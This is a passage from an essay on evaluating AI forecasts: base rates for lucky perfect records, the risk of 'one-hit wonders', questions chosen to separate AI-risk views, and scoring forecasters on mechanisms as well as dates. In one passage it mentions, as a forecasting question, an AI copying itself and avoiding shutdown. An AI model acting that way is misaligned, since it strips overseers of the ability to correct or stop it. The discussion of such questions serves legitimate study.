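Now suppose that four of the 400 have real skill and answer each question correctly 90% of the time. Each of them has a 43% chance of a perfect record (0.9⁸), so on average about 1.7 skilled people and 1.5 lucky guessers will have one. An outsider who sees a perfect record should therefore be only about 53% confident that the person is skilled. If the same person then answers eight new questions correctly, that confidence should rise to about 99%. With hundreds of people in the first round, a few guessers were likely to get perfect records, but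 each of them has only a 1 in 256 chance of doing it again.

This calculation assumes the questions are independent, which the tournament's AI questions were not. If people had perfect records simply because they were optimistic about language models, eight more questions of the same type, asked during the same boom, wouldn't show that.

Christina Fang and Jerker Denrell argue in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* that someone who correctly predicts an extreme event may have worse judgement than other forecasters. Extreme events are rare, so a careful forecaster seldom predicts one. Someone who overreacts to every promising sign predicts them often and is usually wrong, but is occasionally right when everyone else is wrong. NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* describes such people as possible "one-hit wonders". Fang and Denrell found evidence for their argument in a mathematical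 model, two laboratory experiments and professionals' forecasts.

This problem arises for events like a big, sudden advance in AI. If AGI arrives in 2028, the people who predicted that year will look prescient, but some of them will have been predicting imminent AGI for a long time. The remedy is to look at everything a person predicted, including the failures and the dull successes. Kokotajlo does fairly well by this standard, because his essay made many claims about several different years, and some of them were modest. For instance, he said that AI wouldn't raise economic growth by 2026, and that there would be no self-driving cars.

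### Questions that would separate the views

Questions on which everyone agrees are useless for this purpose, so some researchers have looked for better ones. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people who were very worried that AI would cause a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction by 2100 and 11 who were not. Most of the second group were superforecasters. The two groups spent eight weeks in 2023 looking for events that could happen by 2030 and would change their minds.

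One of the best questions they found was whether METR or a similar organisation would discover that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. On average, they expected the answer to shrink the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Questions about AI's near-term economic effects and many of its abilities separated the groups even less. This isn't surprising, because the two sides agreed on much of what would happen first. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would exceed human performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. But the worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this in 2450.

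Rosenberg and colleagues were studying risk, and there may be better questions for judging forecasts of when AGI will arrive. Some of the 2022 tournament's questions are due in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that AGI exists, which superforecasters put at 1% and the experts at 9%. If he has, the odds in the experts' favour would be multiplied by nine. If he hasn't, the odds in the superforecasters' favour would be multiplied by only 0.99/0.91, or about 1.09. Other questions due that year could show whether changes in AI are reaching the wider economy. They cover the share of people in rich countries who are working or looking for work, and the share of the American economy made up of software and information services.

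The 2030 results will also let the Forecasting Research Institute test more directly whether accuracy carries over to longer periods, by checking whether the people who did best on two- and three-year questions also did best on eight-year ones. If they didn't, the case for trusting them about AGI in 2045 would be much weaker. The institute can run a similar test with its newer panel, whose members forecast both METR's time horizon and the arrival of AGI in the same survey.

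Some useful questions could be answered sooner. Sarma and colleagues suggest two events that should make people reconsider the assumptions behind late dates for AGI: AI completing software projects of several weeks without help, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. These events can test people's judgement only if both sides give probabilities for them in advance. Steven Byrnes's proposed experiment, in which a language model would have to learn linear algebra from textbooks, would also be a useful test, because he and his critics have different expectations about what future models could do.

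### Scoring mechanism judgements as well as dates

Two people can give the same date for different reasons. Suppose both think AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2032. One assigns 40% to it coming from larger language models and 10% to a new method, and the other assigns the reverse. If it then becomes clear that language models can't get there by 2032, the first should lower their probability to 10/60, or about 17%, and the second only to 40/90, or about 44%. Someone who recorded only the date couldn't tell the two forecasters apart until 2032.

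Recording the reasons for a forecast also lets readers learn from one that was partly right. Some years ago, Cotra estimated when transformative AI would arrive from how much computing power it might need, how much companies would spend, how quickly chips would become cheaper and how quickly training methods would improve. According to Scott Alexander's later review of such estimates, quoted in a comment below *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, her forecasts of spending and chip prices were close, but she expected training methods to become 30% more efficient each year, and the true figure was about 200%. Over five years, efficiency would grow about 4-fold at the rate she expected and 243-fold at the true rate. Alexander traced the error mainly to her reliance on a single study of one task. Someone who looked only at her final date would have learned that she was too cautious, but not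 which part of her method to keep.

Judging whether a forecaster got the mechanism right can also reveal luck. In 2018, Brooks predicted that a new "next big thing" in AI would appear between 2023 and 2027, and that someone had already written the paper that would make it possible. Language models became the next big thing in 2023, and the paper that introduced the transformer dates from 2017. But Brooks says he had no idea it would be language models. His forecast shows a useful sense of how long ideas take to spread, but it doesn't show that he could recognise the right idea in advance. Kokotajlo likewise predicted the right year for AI agents but was wrong about how companies would train them.

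Forecasting groups have begun to ask more directly about mechanisms. Some experts think AI will improve explosively once it speeds up its own development, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes panel questions about this process. If AI research speeds up as predicted but AI's abilities don't improve any faster, people who expected an explosion will have been right about the pace of research but wrong about its effect.

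Brooks has also added predictions about what will happen by 2036, without exact dates. He expects the hands of humanoid robots to remain "pathetic" compared with human ones. A judge could test this by giving robots and people the same objects to handle. He also expects companies to surround language models with "lots of mechanism to keep them boxed in", but almost any future could fit that description. To make the prediction scorable, he would have to say what the mechanisms must do and how common they must be, and give a probability.
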